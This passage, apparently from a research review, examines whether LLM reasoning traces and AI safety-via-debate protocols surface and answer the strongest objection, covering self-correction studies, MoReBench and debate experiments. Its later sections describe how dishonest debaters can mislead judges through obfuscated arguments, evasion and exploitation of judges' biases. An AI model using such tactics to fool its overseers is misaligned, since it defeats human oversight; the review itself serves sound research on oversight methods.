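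Judges may also give credit for mentioning an objection without answering it, and some grading schemes build this in. In *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues (2025) graded school essays on five levels for their use of counterarguments, and their example for one level is an essay that acknowledges specific opposing views. That is reasonable for schoolchildren, who are learning to notice other views. But on the same scale, a reasoning trace would get some credit for granting that people may worry about service cuts without answering that worry.

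A stricter rubric helps only if the judge can apply it. Peczuh and colleagues found that models did worse on skills where neighbouring levels differed subtly, and the difference between mentioning and answering an objection can be subtle. *When Rubrics Change* (Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on applying six critical-thinking rubrics, including the one on counterarguments, to essays from the same collection. GPT-5 chose the same level as the human graders 53.2% of the time. Its agreement with them, allowing for chance and near misses, was 0.476. Peczuh and colleagues had required their first group of human graders to reach 0.6 with one another before grading alone.

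*Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) found no better results when six leading models graded students' counterarguments to AI-generated text. For five of the six, agreement with human graders was 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper describes this as general alignment, which seems to overstate the agreement.

Training on human grades is the best-tested remedy. Ashok Kumar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on some of the rubrics and tested it on the others. Its agreement with human graders rose from 0.251 to 0.346 on new essays, and to 0.412 when the training had included human grades for the same essays on different rubrics. Both figures are still below GPT-5's. Training on expert ratings also stopped a model from giving near-perfect scores to worthless critiques, as described earlier. A council that wants to grade many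 traces could therefore have a few people grade a sample of replies and use their grades to train, or at least check, the judge.

Neither training nor a change of judge makes up for an objection missing from the list. When Ma and colleagues swapped judges, both models were given the reviewers' comments. Someone testing the free-bus trace has to supply the objections. If the tester lists only B and C, the plain average rises to 75%, the weighted average to 58% and the score on the strongest objection to 50%. All three calculations are correct, and a judge who has never thought of service cuts has no reason to question them.

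## What reasoning traces do with contrary considerations

Real reasoning traces often contain second thoughts. A model writes "wait" or "but what if" and goes back over its work, and a reader may think that it has tested its conclusion thoroughly. Most research on such passages uses questions with known answers, because a program can then check whether a second thought improved the answer. A smaller body of work looks at contested questions, which are closer to the council's decision about bus fares.

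### Checks after the first answer

Suppose a model gets 42 as the answer to a mathematics problem, writes "let me verify", gets 42 again by another method and stops. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often a passage like this changes the answer in *First Try Matters*. They had a language model read each trace line by line and mark every line that gave an answer to the problem or left only a trivial step to one. The marking model only had to recognise what quantity the question asked for, not solve the problem. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidate answers it marked in a sample of 100 traces.

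A program then compared each candidate with the correct answer. Kang and colleagues count the text between two successive candidates as one reflection, and sort reflections by what happened to the answer:

| Answer before | Answer after | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
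| Right | Wrong | Neither |

They applied this to eight open-weight models from 2025, with 3,427 traces from each on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of each model's traces and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easier problems. On the hardest sets, the first candidate came late in the trace and fewer candidates followed it.

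Training on examples of successful correction didn't teach two small 2024 models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a corrected mistake from none to all. At every share, the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time.

The 2025 count uses a broad definition of reflection that includes any text between two candidate answers, even a restatement with no checking in it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) more strictly counts a step as a reflection only if the model explicitly refers to its own reasoning and checks, criticises or reconsiders it. *FoE* (2026) likewise requires explicit self-verification or self-doubt. Some of the confirmatory passages in the 2025 count would probably not qualify under either rule, so the 90% figure isn't a failure rate for serious checks.

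In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into seventeen categories, four of them kinds of reflection. In the most common kind, the model checks its work for errors. Much less often, it works out why an attempt failed, considers what would have happened under different conditions, or changes its strategy as a result.

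In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 was working on a geometry problem in which a quadrilateral inside a triangle had an area of 288, but the coordinates supplied with the figure gave the whole triangle an area of only 81. The model identified the contradiction, inferred that the coordinates were just for drawing the figure, and started again without them. More often, the models restarted without identifying what had gone wrong.

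The January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five of its wrong first answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model from the same period, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace off after the first wrong answer and, with instructions and worked examples, prompted the model to diagnose the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models got 43 of the 62 right, which is good evidence that they could have solved many of the problems they had originally failed. It is weaker evidence that the prompt caused the improvement, because the models might have corrected some of the answers on any second attempt. Every case began with a wrong answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how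 often the same prompt would lead a model to abandon a right one.

These patterns may be changing. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer model that wrote about three times as many steps per problem as DeepSeek-R1. Self-monitoring made up a larger share of its correct traces than of its incorrect ones, which was not true of the older models. Its traces still rarely identified the cause of an error.

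### Bias towards the answer already held

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. To look for it in a reasoning trace, researchers need to know what the model would have answered before writing the trace.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) estimated this from the probabilities that a model gave to each option of a multiple-choice question when it answered directly. It measured the strength of the belief by entropy, scaled from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for equal probability on every option. With five options, a model that gives 96% to one and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of about 0.14.

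Mistral-7B wrote out its reasoning on common-sense questions, and four stronger models voted on which option the reasoning supported. When Mistral-7B began with a strong belief about a question, its reasoning was shorter, more often supported the option it already favoured, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. Reasoning like this is likely to leave out the best case for a rival answer.

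Models were also less likely to follow reasoning that contradicted a strong belief. Wan and colleagues gave OLMo2-7B rationales that Mistral-7B had written for options OLMo2-7B had not favoured. Each rationale contained enough information to settle the question. OLMo2-7B adopted the rationale's answer 78% of the time when its own belief was weak and 50% of the time when it was strong.

The three models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, have seven or eight billion parameters, and were not trained as reasoning models. The link between strong beliefs and one-sided reasoning is also only a correlation. Some questions are easy, and on those a model's confidence and brevity are both justified.

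*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) controlled the evidence instead. Its program generates puzzles about invented things with nonsense names, so that models can't rely on knowledge of the world. In a simplified version, a model reads that Atools normally glow and that Kitylu is an Atool, and answers yes when asked whether Kitylu glows. It then reads either a fact that supports this conclusion or one that makes Kitylu an exception, and answers again. The paper measures bias as the model's accuracy after supporting evidence minus its accuracy after defeating evidence.

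The team tested nine models from 2024 to 2026, one of them with and without its thinking mode, on two kinds of puzzle. One kind involved general rules and exceptions, and the other involved properties inherited through a hierarchy of categories. In 17 of 19 tests, the models did significantly better with supporting evidence. The largest gap was for GPT-5.1 on rules and exceptions, where it was right 97% of the time after supporting evidence and 3.5% after defeating evidence.

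Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode cut its gap on rules and exceptions from 67 percentage points to about 1. (The 1-point gap was still statistically significant, so it counts among the 17.) But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a 67-point gap on the same puzzles and almost none on inheritance. The study included only two reasoning set-ups, so it is hard to say when thinking removes the bias.

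After each update on rules and exceptions, the testers also asked whether the new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. When the fact defeated the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly chose "weakened" 95% of the time but answered the main question correctly only 20% of the time. In the free-bus case, this would be like granting that lost fares could force service cuts and then recommending free buses anyway, without answering the objection.

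Some of the gap may come from difficulty, or from a tendency to keep the earlier answer, rather than from bias. After supporting evidence a model can be right by repeating its answer, but after defeating evidence it has to work out a new one. Sadhu and colleagues scored the models' answers, not their traces, so the results don't show whether a model considered the exception at length and dismissed it for a bad reason or never considered it.

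### When confirmation is the right result

If a model's first answer is right, every sound check it makes afterwards will confirm that answer. A good model will therefore produce many confirmatory checks, and these aren't failures.

The share of reflections that correct an answer also understates how much checking achieves. Suppose a model writes 100 traces with five reflections in each, and its first candidate answer is right in 80 traces. If it corrects four of the 20 wrong answers, only 4 of the 500 reflections (0.8%) are corrective, but the model has removed a fifth of its errors.

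Results for Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, are close to these invented figures. Its average accuracy was 80.9% when Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop its traces at the first candidate answer, and 84.7% when they let the traces continue. The later text therefore removed about a fifth of the errors overall, more than half on the easiest of the five problem sets and about a sixth on the hardest. The detector may sometimes have stopped a trace too soon, which would exaggerate the benefit, but the extra checking clearly helped.

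Models also do much of their checking before they reach a first answer, so a count that starts at the first answer misses it. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats this earlier checking as a separate category. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that it is more common than later checking. They mapped 1,260 traces from five models from 2024 and 2025, recording which steps support, check or contradict others. The reasoning models checked an intermediate step 19.1 times per trace on average and the final answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly contradicted one of its earlier steps, the replacement was more likely than the original to be correct and to contribute to a correct final answer.

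*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) counted disagreement anywhere in a trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro read several models' responses to 8,262 problems and recorded whether each contained a clash between competing views, and whether the model reconciled them. In one rewriting task, DeepSeek-R1 objected that its own draft "adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original". After adjustment for length, QwQ's traces were 29 percentage points more likely to contain such a clash than the responses of the ordinary model it was built from, and 34 points more likely to contain a reconciliation.

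This disagreement was more common on harder problems, which seems to contradict the finding that models reflect more on easier ones. The two studies probably counted different things. On a hard problem, a model raises conflicting views before reaching its first answer, while on an easy one it answers early and then repeats the calculation. But Gemini recorded only whether a reconciliation was present, so the figures don't show whether the model settled on the better view.

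Repeating a calculation also differs from considering an objection, because everything needed to find a mistake in a sum is on the page, while the objection about service cuts depends on something missing from the free-bus trace. So the low correction rates in mathematics are not good evidence that models ignore objections to policies, and a model that checks its algebra well may still be bad at finding objections.

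### Tasks with no single right answer

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested self-criticism on an open-ended task with definite rules. They asked eight models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025 to supply trick questions of the kind psychologists use to measure reflective thinking. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a published test.

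A panel of three model judges passed 23% of the questions the models first wrote. For each failure, the model that had written the question explained what was wrong, wrote advice to itself and tried again. This raised the share of valid questions to 44%, counting those that had passed the first time. Only about 27% of the replacements succeeded, not far above the 23% rate for first attempts. Of the replacements that failed, 85% broke the same kind of rule as the original. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more from reflection than the others did.

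The judges agreed only moderately with human raters (kappa = 0.54), so the exact rates are uncertain. The repeated failures are still worrying for anyone who relies on a model's self-criticism, because these models had the criticism in their context when they tried again.

Lee and colleagues had their five models take a side on 24 debatable statements, such as "We should prohibit flag burning", and give reasons. These traces typically moved from one planned sub-argument to the next, whereas traces on science questions more often reached the same conclusion a second time by a separate route. A sequence of sub-arguments can include objections, but a model working through the sequence may cover each item without checking whether one of them defeats the rest.

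### What moral reasoning traces leave out

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of traces on contested questions. Its 1,000 moral dilemmas range from whether to force down an unappetising meal a friend has cooked to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each case, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least twenty criteria for good reasoning, 23,018 in all, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important to include) to −3 (critically harmful).

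The criteria fall into five dimensions. "Identifying" covers the relevant considerations and assumptions. "Clear process" covers explicit, well-supported reasoning, and "logical process" covers how the considerations relate to one another. "Helpful outcome" and "harmless outcome" concern the advice. If the bus question were one of the cases, noticing that lost fares could force service cuts would fall under "identifying", and weighing those cuts against the gain to poorer riders would fall under "logical process".

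Chiu and colleagues used GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to check whether each trace met each criterion. They tested fourteen models from 2025 on half of the cases. The table gives the percentage of criteria met by each of five models and the average for all fourteen.

| Model | Identifying | Clear process | Logical process | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
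| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

(The paper's text gives a lower average for logical process, 41.5%, but the fourteen published scores average 47.9%.)

On these figures, the traces left out nearly half of what the experts wanted them to identify, and they did even worse at relating the considerations to one another. In one case about AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients. In another, about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consider that students who relied on the tutor might think less for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament. GPT-5-mini made that connection. The scores for harmless outcomes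 are much higher, perhaps partly because a trace can satisfy a criterion against bad advice by giving no advice.

The comparison between companies is less reliable than the table suggests. The judge read the actual traces of open-weight models, but for closed models such as GPT-5 it generally read only summaries, which may have left out some considerations. Trace length also affects scores, because a longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families the smallest model had the highest overall score, and when Chiu and colleagues adjusted for length, the order partly reversed.

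Good human reasoning also leaves things out. Experts asked to write high-quality traces of about 500 words on thirty of the cases averaged 0.53, where 1 is perfect. A second group, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. These scores show that the criteria don't favour one side of a dilemma and that meeting all of them would be an unreasonable standard for a short argument.

### Incomplete reasoning or over-strict criteria?

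Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. They first gave models the experts' task of writing a list of criteria for a case. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the experts' criteria by weight. The same models' ordinary answers to the dilemmas scored between 68.2 and 71.9. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, captured 81.2% with its list and scored 54.4 with its answers.

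A list of twenty or more criteria has room for points that an essay would leave out, so some of this gap is expected. Still, a model may be able to name a consideration that its answer omits, and a reader can check by asking separately for a list.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria are too demanding. The experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever position those answers took. But some criteria combine two requirements, or add a word such as "honestly" that makes them harder to meet. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria as breaking the instructions and rewrote them in more general terms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. With the revised criteria, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

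That is a serious challenge to the pessimistic reading of MoReBench, but a higher score on easier criteria doesn't prove better reasoning. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small 2025 model, scored 89.0, slightly ahead of the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take such results to show that small models already have most of the relevant moral concepts. The new criteria may instead be so general that almost any sensible answer meets them. "Considers the effects on passengers" is more general than "considers whether lost fares would force service cuts", and the free-bus trace meets the first but not the second.

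Their comparison of the lists partly supports this worry. Across 100 cases and eleven models, they looked for criteria that only the experts or only a model had written. Models supplied more than twice as many of these overall, but a large share were about reasoning well, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or framing the dilemma in a balanced way. Objection A describes a particular consequence, and the experts more often supplied consequences of this kind that the models had missed, including effects on institutions, the public and people's careers.

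The reanalysis scored the models' open-ended responses, whereas the main MoReBench results are for traces. Higher scores for the responses therefore don't show that the traces were more complete. In the original study, the two sets of scores correlated only weakly across models until the researchers adjusted for length.

### Mentioning a consideration and using it

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a critique of current tests of moral reasoning, that a model can mention a morally relevant consideration without using it in its reasoning. A benchmark that checks off criteria may therefore reward a model for listing points it never uses, and penalise one that takes a point into account without stating it. They also think that MoReBench's adjustment for length encourages short texts that meet the criteria but show little of the reasoning.

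The benchmark has some protection against rewarding traces that only list considerations, because its criteria for logical process cover how considerations interact. Models score low on that dimension, which fits the critics' suspicion that they are better at naming considerations than at using them. But the judge gives a yes or no for each criterion, and a sentence such as "service cuts must be weighed against affordability" might earn a yes without any weighing. Even when a trace does weigh considerations, the weighing may not have affected the answer.

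None of these studies identified the strongest objection to a model's conclusion and then graded the trace's reply to it. *MoReBench* comes closest, because it uses criteria weighted by experts and scores the traces themselves. But about a third of its criteria, or seven or eight in a typical case, have the top weight of +3, and its scores by dimension count every criterion equally, so a trace can omit the most important one and still get a respectable score. Every trace scored in this research comes from a model released in 2025 or earlier.

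Researchers could test this directly with Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated arguments. They could ask a model whether it accepts a position, then grade whether its trace raises and answers the critique with the greatest weight. They could then add that critique to the prompt and ask again. If the model now answers the critique well, the first trace fell short because the model didn't find or state the objection. If it still answers badly, giving it better objections won't be enough.

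## Whether an opponent forces the strongest objection to be answered

A model that writes a reasoning trace has no opponent, so nobody gains by pointing out what the trace has missed. In a debate, the critic can gain by doing so. The argument that an opponent will therefore force the proposer to deal with the strongest objection has four premises:

1. The critic does best by raising the strongest objection.
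2. The critic can find it.
3. The proposer loses if it leaves the objection unanswered.
4. The judge can tell whether the proposer has answered it.

Irving and colleagues' central claim in their case for debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This claim depends on all four steps, although they don't set out their case that way. They accept that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

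### Why a critic would choose the strongest objection

In human debate competitions, judges penalise a team that fails to respond to all of its opponents' arguments. Irving and colleagues propose instead that a debater can win by finding a flaw in just one of the other side's arguments. A critic of the free-bus proposal then has no reason to write about retraining when it could write about service cuts.

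The logic is clearest in a debate with only two statements. The proposer makes a statement x about a question q, the critic replies with y, and the judge H accepts (1) or rejects (0) the proposer's answer. The proposer can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means there is some statement x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y. The strongest objection is one of those replies, so a proposer facing a perfect critic can't win by preparing only for easy objections.

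Longer debates can settle questions that the judge could not work out alone. Suppose a proposer claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The proposer has to say how many of them lie in each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the critic picks out a wrong one. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about twenty rounds, the dispute has narrowed to whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

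A real critic gains by raising whatever will persuade the judge, which may not be the strongest objection. If the judge is a councillor who cares mostly about traffic, Objection B might win the debate more easily than A. The one-flaw rule also works less well when several moderate objections are decisive only together, as they might be in the case against free buses, because a debate that follows a single line of argument would never add them up. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could give an overall summary of the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it, but they are unsure whether this works when the considerations can't simply be added together.

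The rules can also prevent a critic from using its best objection. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the programs took turns revealing, one at a time. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the pixels, the one arguing for the true digit won 88.9% of the time. The successful lies were concentrated on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The best objection to calling a 5 an 8 is a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the programs could reveal only bright pixels. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern.

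### When the critic can't find the flaw

Models tend to produce a narrow range of arguments, so there is a real risk that a critic will never think of an objection. A critic may also be unable to locate an error. In the prime-counting debate, for example, it has to know which half of the range contains the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew that the conclusion was false. They call these obfuscated arguments.

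Their small example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X, apart from itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But a debater who could reliably identify a false claim for any X could use that ability to find the factors. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

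A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. The honest debater relies on a proof that the quick test is reliable, and the opponent can insist that the proof contains a mistake without identifying it. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would work, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors. They found it harder to tell the sound physics arguments from the flawed ones.

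An obfuscated argument is hard to distinguish from a sound one by checking a few steps, because almost all of its steps are correct. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't identify the dishonest side by the length of its argument either, because honest arguments can be just as long. One honest physics argument had about 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out. To side with the honest debater on a final step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

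In the free-bus debate, this problem would affect the critic's rebuttal more than its first objection. Suppose the critic raises A, and the proposer replies that sixty small savings in the transport budget will make up for the lost fares. The critic may have good reason to think the savings can't add up to that much. But if it can't identify which of the sixty estimates are too high, a judge who checks five of them may find nothing wrong. The strongest objection would then have received a detailed reply that doesn't answer it.

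Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are either short enough for a debater to find a single flaw or robust enough to hold up unless they contain many flaws. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, which is good evidence that skilled people can do it but doesn't show how often models would.

### Probabilities in place of objections

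*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes which side has to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate the flaw in an argument, the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and the estimator wins.

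In the bus example, the estimator might give each of the sixty savings a 95% chance of being achieved. If the savings are independent and the plan needs all of them, its chance of success is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The prover can defend the plan only by finding savings that clearly deserve a higher probability.

The same arithmetic would defeat some honest arguments. If all sixty savings were certain, estimating each at 95% would be only slightly wrong, but it would lower the plan's estimated chance of success from 100% to 5%. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. A plan that needed only forty of the sixty savings would be stable, because it would almost certainly get forty even at 95% each.

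Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument whose subproblems the debaters can solve. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with comparable computing effort, even if the prover's argument is unstable. When stability fails, the protocol may therefore reject a true conclusion, but it still protects against false ones. Both theorems are about idealised debaters and depend on exact definitions. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the work caused an error in the main theorem, which the 2026 version corrects.

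This protocol might not help a council that wants to hear the strongest objection, because the estimator can win without stating any objection. The council would learn from a 5% estimate that the plan is unlikely to work, but not why, and service cuts might never come up.

Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a protocol with the opposite drawback. It avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out a complete argument. For a computer program, this would mean documentation so thorough that it already answered every plausible criticism. That is close to Johnson's ideal of an argument with a full dialectical tier. But the debater must do much more work than if it had to spell out only the small part of the argument that the opponent disputes.

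### What a critic adds when the judge can see the answer

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge, without training any of the models for debate. On 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the proposer's solution before the judge ruled on it. The judge could read the problem and the solution, so the debaters had no hidden facts to reveal. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

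The table shows the gain from adding a critic, in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution itself, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
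| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. When the judge was given a simpler prompt, it did better in consultancy, and the first gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat that as the more robust estimate.

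Where debate helped, it mostly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions, lowering that rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. A second consultant didn't have the same effect on the programming problems, so the benefit seems to come from criticism rather than from more text.

In the three successful pairings, the critic told right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge did when it read the solution alone. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage. The judges in those two pairings also checked less for themselves after a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony. Because the critic's lack of advantage and the judges' reduced checking occurred in the same two pairings, the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

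The critics' mistakes matter for the second premise. The critics approved wrong solutions more often than they invented objections, especially on the puzzles. When a critic missed the flaw, the judge received a wrong answer that two models had endorsed.

### Whether the proposer's reply makes a difference

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates without rebuttal speeches, so the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Macro-F1 didn't measurably change.

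This counts against the third premise, at least for tasks like these, because the verdict hardly depended on whether the proposer replied. Replies probably mattered little because the judge could check the objection. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through the program with that input and see whether it does, without a reply from the proposer. The critic helps by telling the judge where to look. Rebuttals also gave proposers with wrong solutions another chance to mislead the judge, but those proposers seldom succeeded.

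Rebuttals may still be useful on a question like free buses. A judge can't learn from the recommendation whether a national grant would replace the fares. If only the proposer knows about the grant, the judge needs the proposer's reply. The experiment also measured verdicts, not the quality of replies, so excellent and evasive rebuttals could produce the same scores if judges check everything themselves. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals are useful when developers use debate to train models.

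### Dropped arguments and confident debaters

Rules about unanswered objections matter more when the judge can't check the objections. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers responded with rules that kept debaters from changing the subject. Each side had to state explicit claims and objections, one claim was chosen with its objection for the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

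The organisers also added a form of cross-examination to deal with ambiguous statements. When a debater makes a statement, they save a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of what was said afterwards, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the later debate.

Commitment also made a large difference in the digit game. When the liar didn't have to name its wrong digit in advance, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell from 88.9% to 74.4%.

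In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) told debaters to address every major opposing argument because "dropped arguments are considered conceded". But they told judges to assess the strength of a dropped argument first, and only then consider how much the missing reply hurt the side that dropped it.

If judges followed the rule given to the debaters, a critic could gain an advantage by raising ten objections like C, more than the proposer had room to answer. The instruction to the judges is better because it is based on the objection's strength. The proposer would lose little by not responding on retraining but a great deal by not responding on service cuts. However, the instruction works only if judges can assess an objection without hearing a reply. It also applies only to arguments that somebody has made. The same instructions tell judges not to use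 outside knowledge, so if the critic misses A, a judge who thinks of it is supposed to ignore it.

Prasad and Nguyen mainly wanted to know whether debaters notice when they are losing. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions, pairing different models from a set of ten from 2024 and 2025. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the last ones. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%, but in 61.7% of these debates both sides ended at 75% or more. Even when debaters knew that they faced an identical copy and had exactly a 50% chance of winning, their average estimate rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

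The 2018 rules rely on the losing side to resign, which debaters this confident would rarely do. They might also see little need to answer a damaging objection, although the study didn't test whether more confident debaters answered fewer objections. When models were prompted to consider why each side might win, their confidence rose by only about 3 points.

### Rebuttal or repetition

A long debate may contain many different replies or just the same few claims in new words. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much later speeches return to earlier arguments. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, held eight-turn debates on 71 motions in each of six languages. Another model split each speech into one to four arguments. An embedding model converted each argument's main claim into a vector, a list of numbers representing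 its meaning, scaled to a length of 1.

Let z(a) be the vector for argument a. The prior-argument similarity of a is its similarity to the closest argument b from any earlier turn, and a turn's score is the average over its n arguments:

r(a) = max over all earlier b of z(a) · z(b)

score of the turn = (r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(aₙ)) / n

The product z(a) · z(b) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is close to 1 when the claims have similar meanings. If a speech makes two arguments whose closest earlier matches score 0.9 and 0.5, the speech scores 0.7.

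Suppose a critic has said that lost fares would force service cuts. These three sentences might follow:

| Next sentence | What it does | Likely similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Without fare income, the company would have to run fewer buses." | Repeats the objection | High |
| "Lost fares wouldn't force service cuts, because a grant would replace them." | Answers the objection | High |
| "The new buses will be cleaner." | Changes the subject | Low |

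The formula doesn't account for who is speaking or whether they agree with the earlier claim. A proposer that answered the objection could therefore score as more repetitive than one that ignored it. Lai acknowledges that the score can't distinguish rebuttal from quotation, refinement or restatement, and recommends it only for monitoring debates in bulk. When people labelled 200 pairs of arguments for repetition, their labels correlated with the score at only 0.195.

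The averages are still somewhat informative, since debates with higher similarity tended to get lower quality marks from a separate model judge. Telling debaters to introduce something new in each speech lowered the similarity in all six languages. The judge also gave the English debates higher marks for engagement when the prompt included this instruction, even though it could lead a debater to move on without answering. The gain in Chinese was not statistically significant.

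### Whether the judge can tell

The fourth premise may fail even if the critic raises the right objection. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge will believe the proposer's false opening statement and that no reply will change the judge's mind. Model judges can also disagree with each other. Prasad and Nguyen had a jury of six judge each of their 60 debates between different models, and it was unanimous in only 23. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, although Prasad and Nguyen had tried to choose balanced motions. They decided not to rely on the verdicts.

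Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human judges on debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the stories. Each side described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's case and rebuttal in one of four ways:

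- Anchoring: the speaker leans on information that the judge met early in the debate.
- Verbosity: the speaker takes longer to make the case.
- Fallacies: the speaker uses faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: the speaker uses professional-sounding terms that add nothing.

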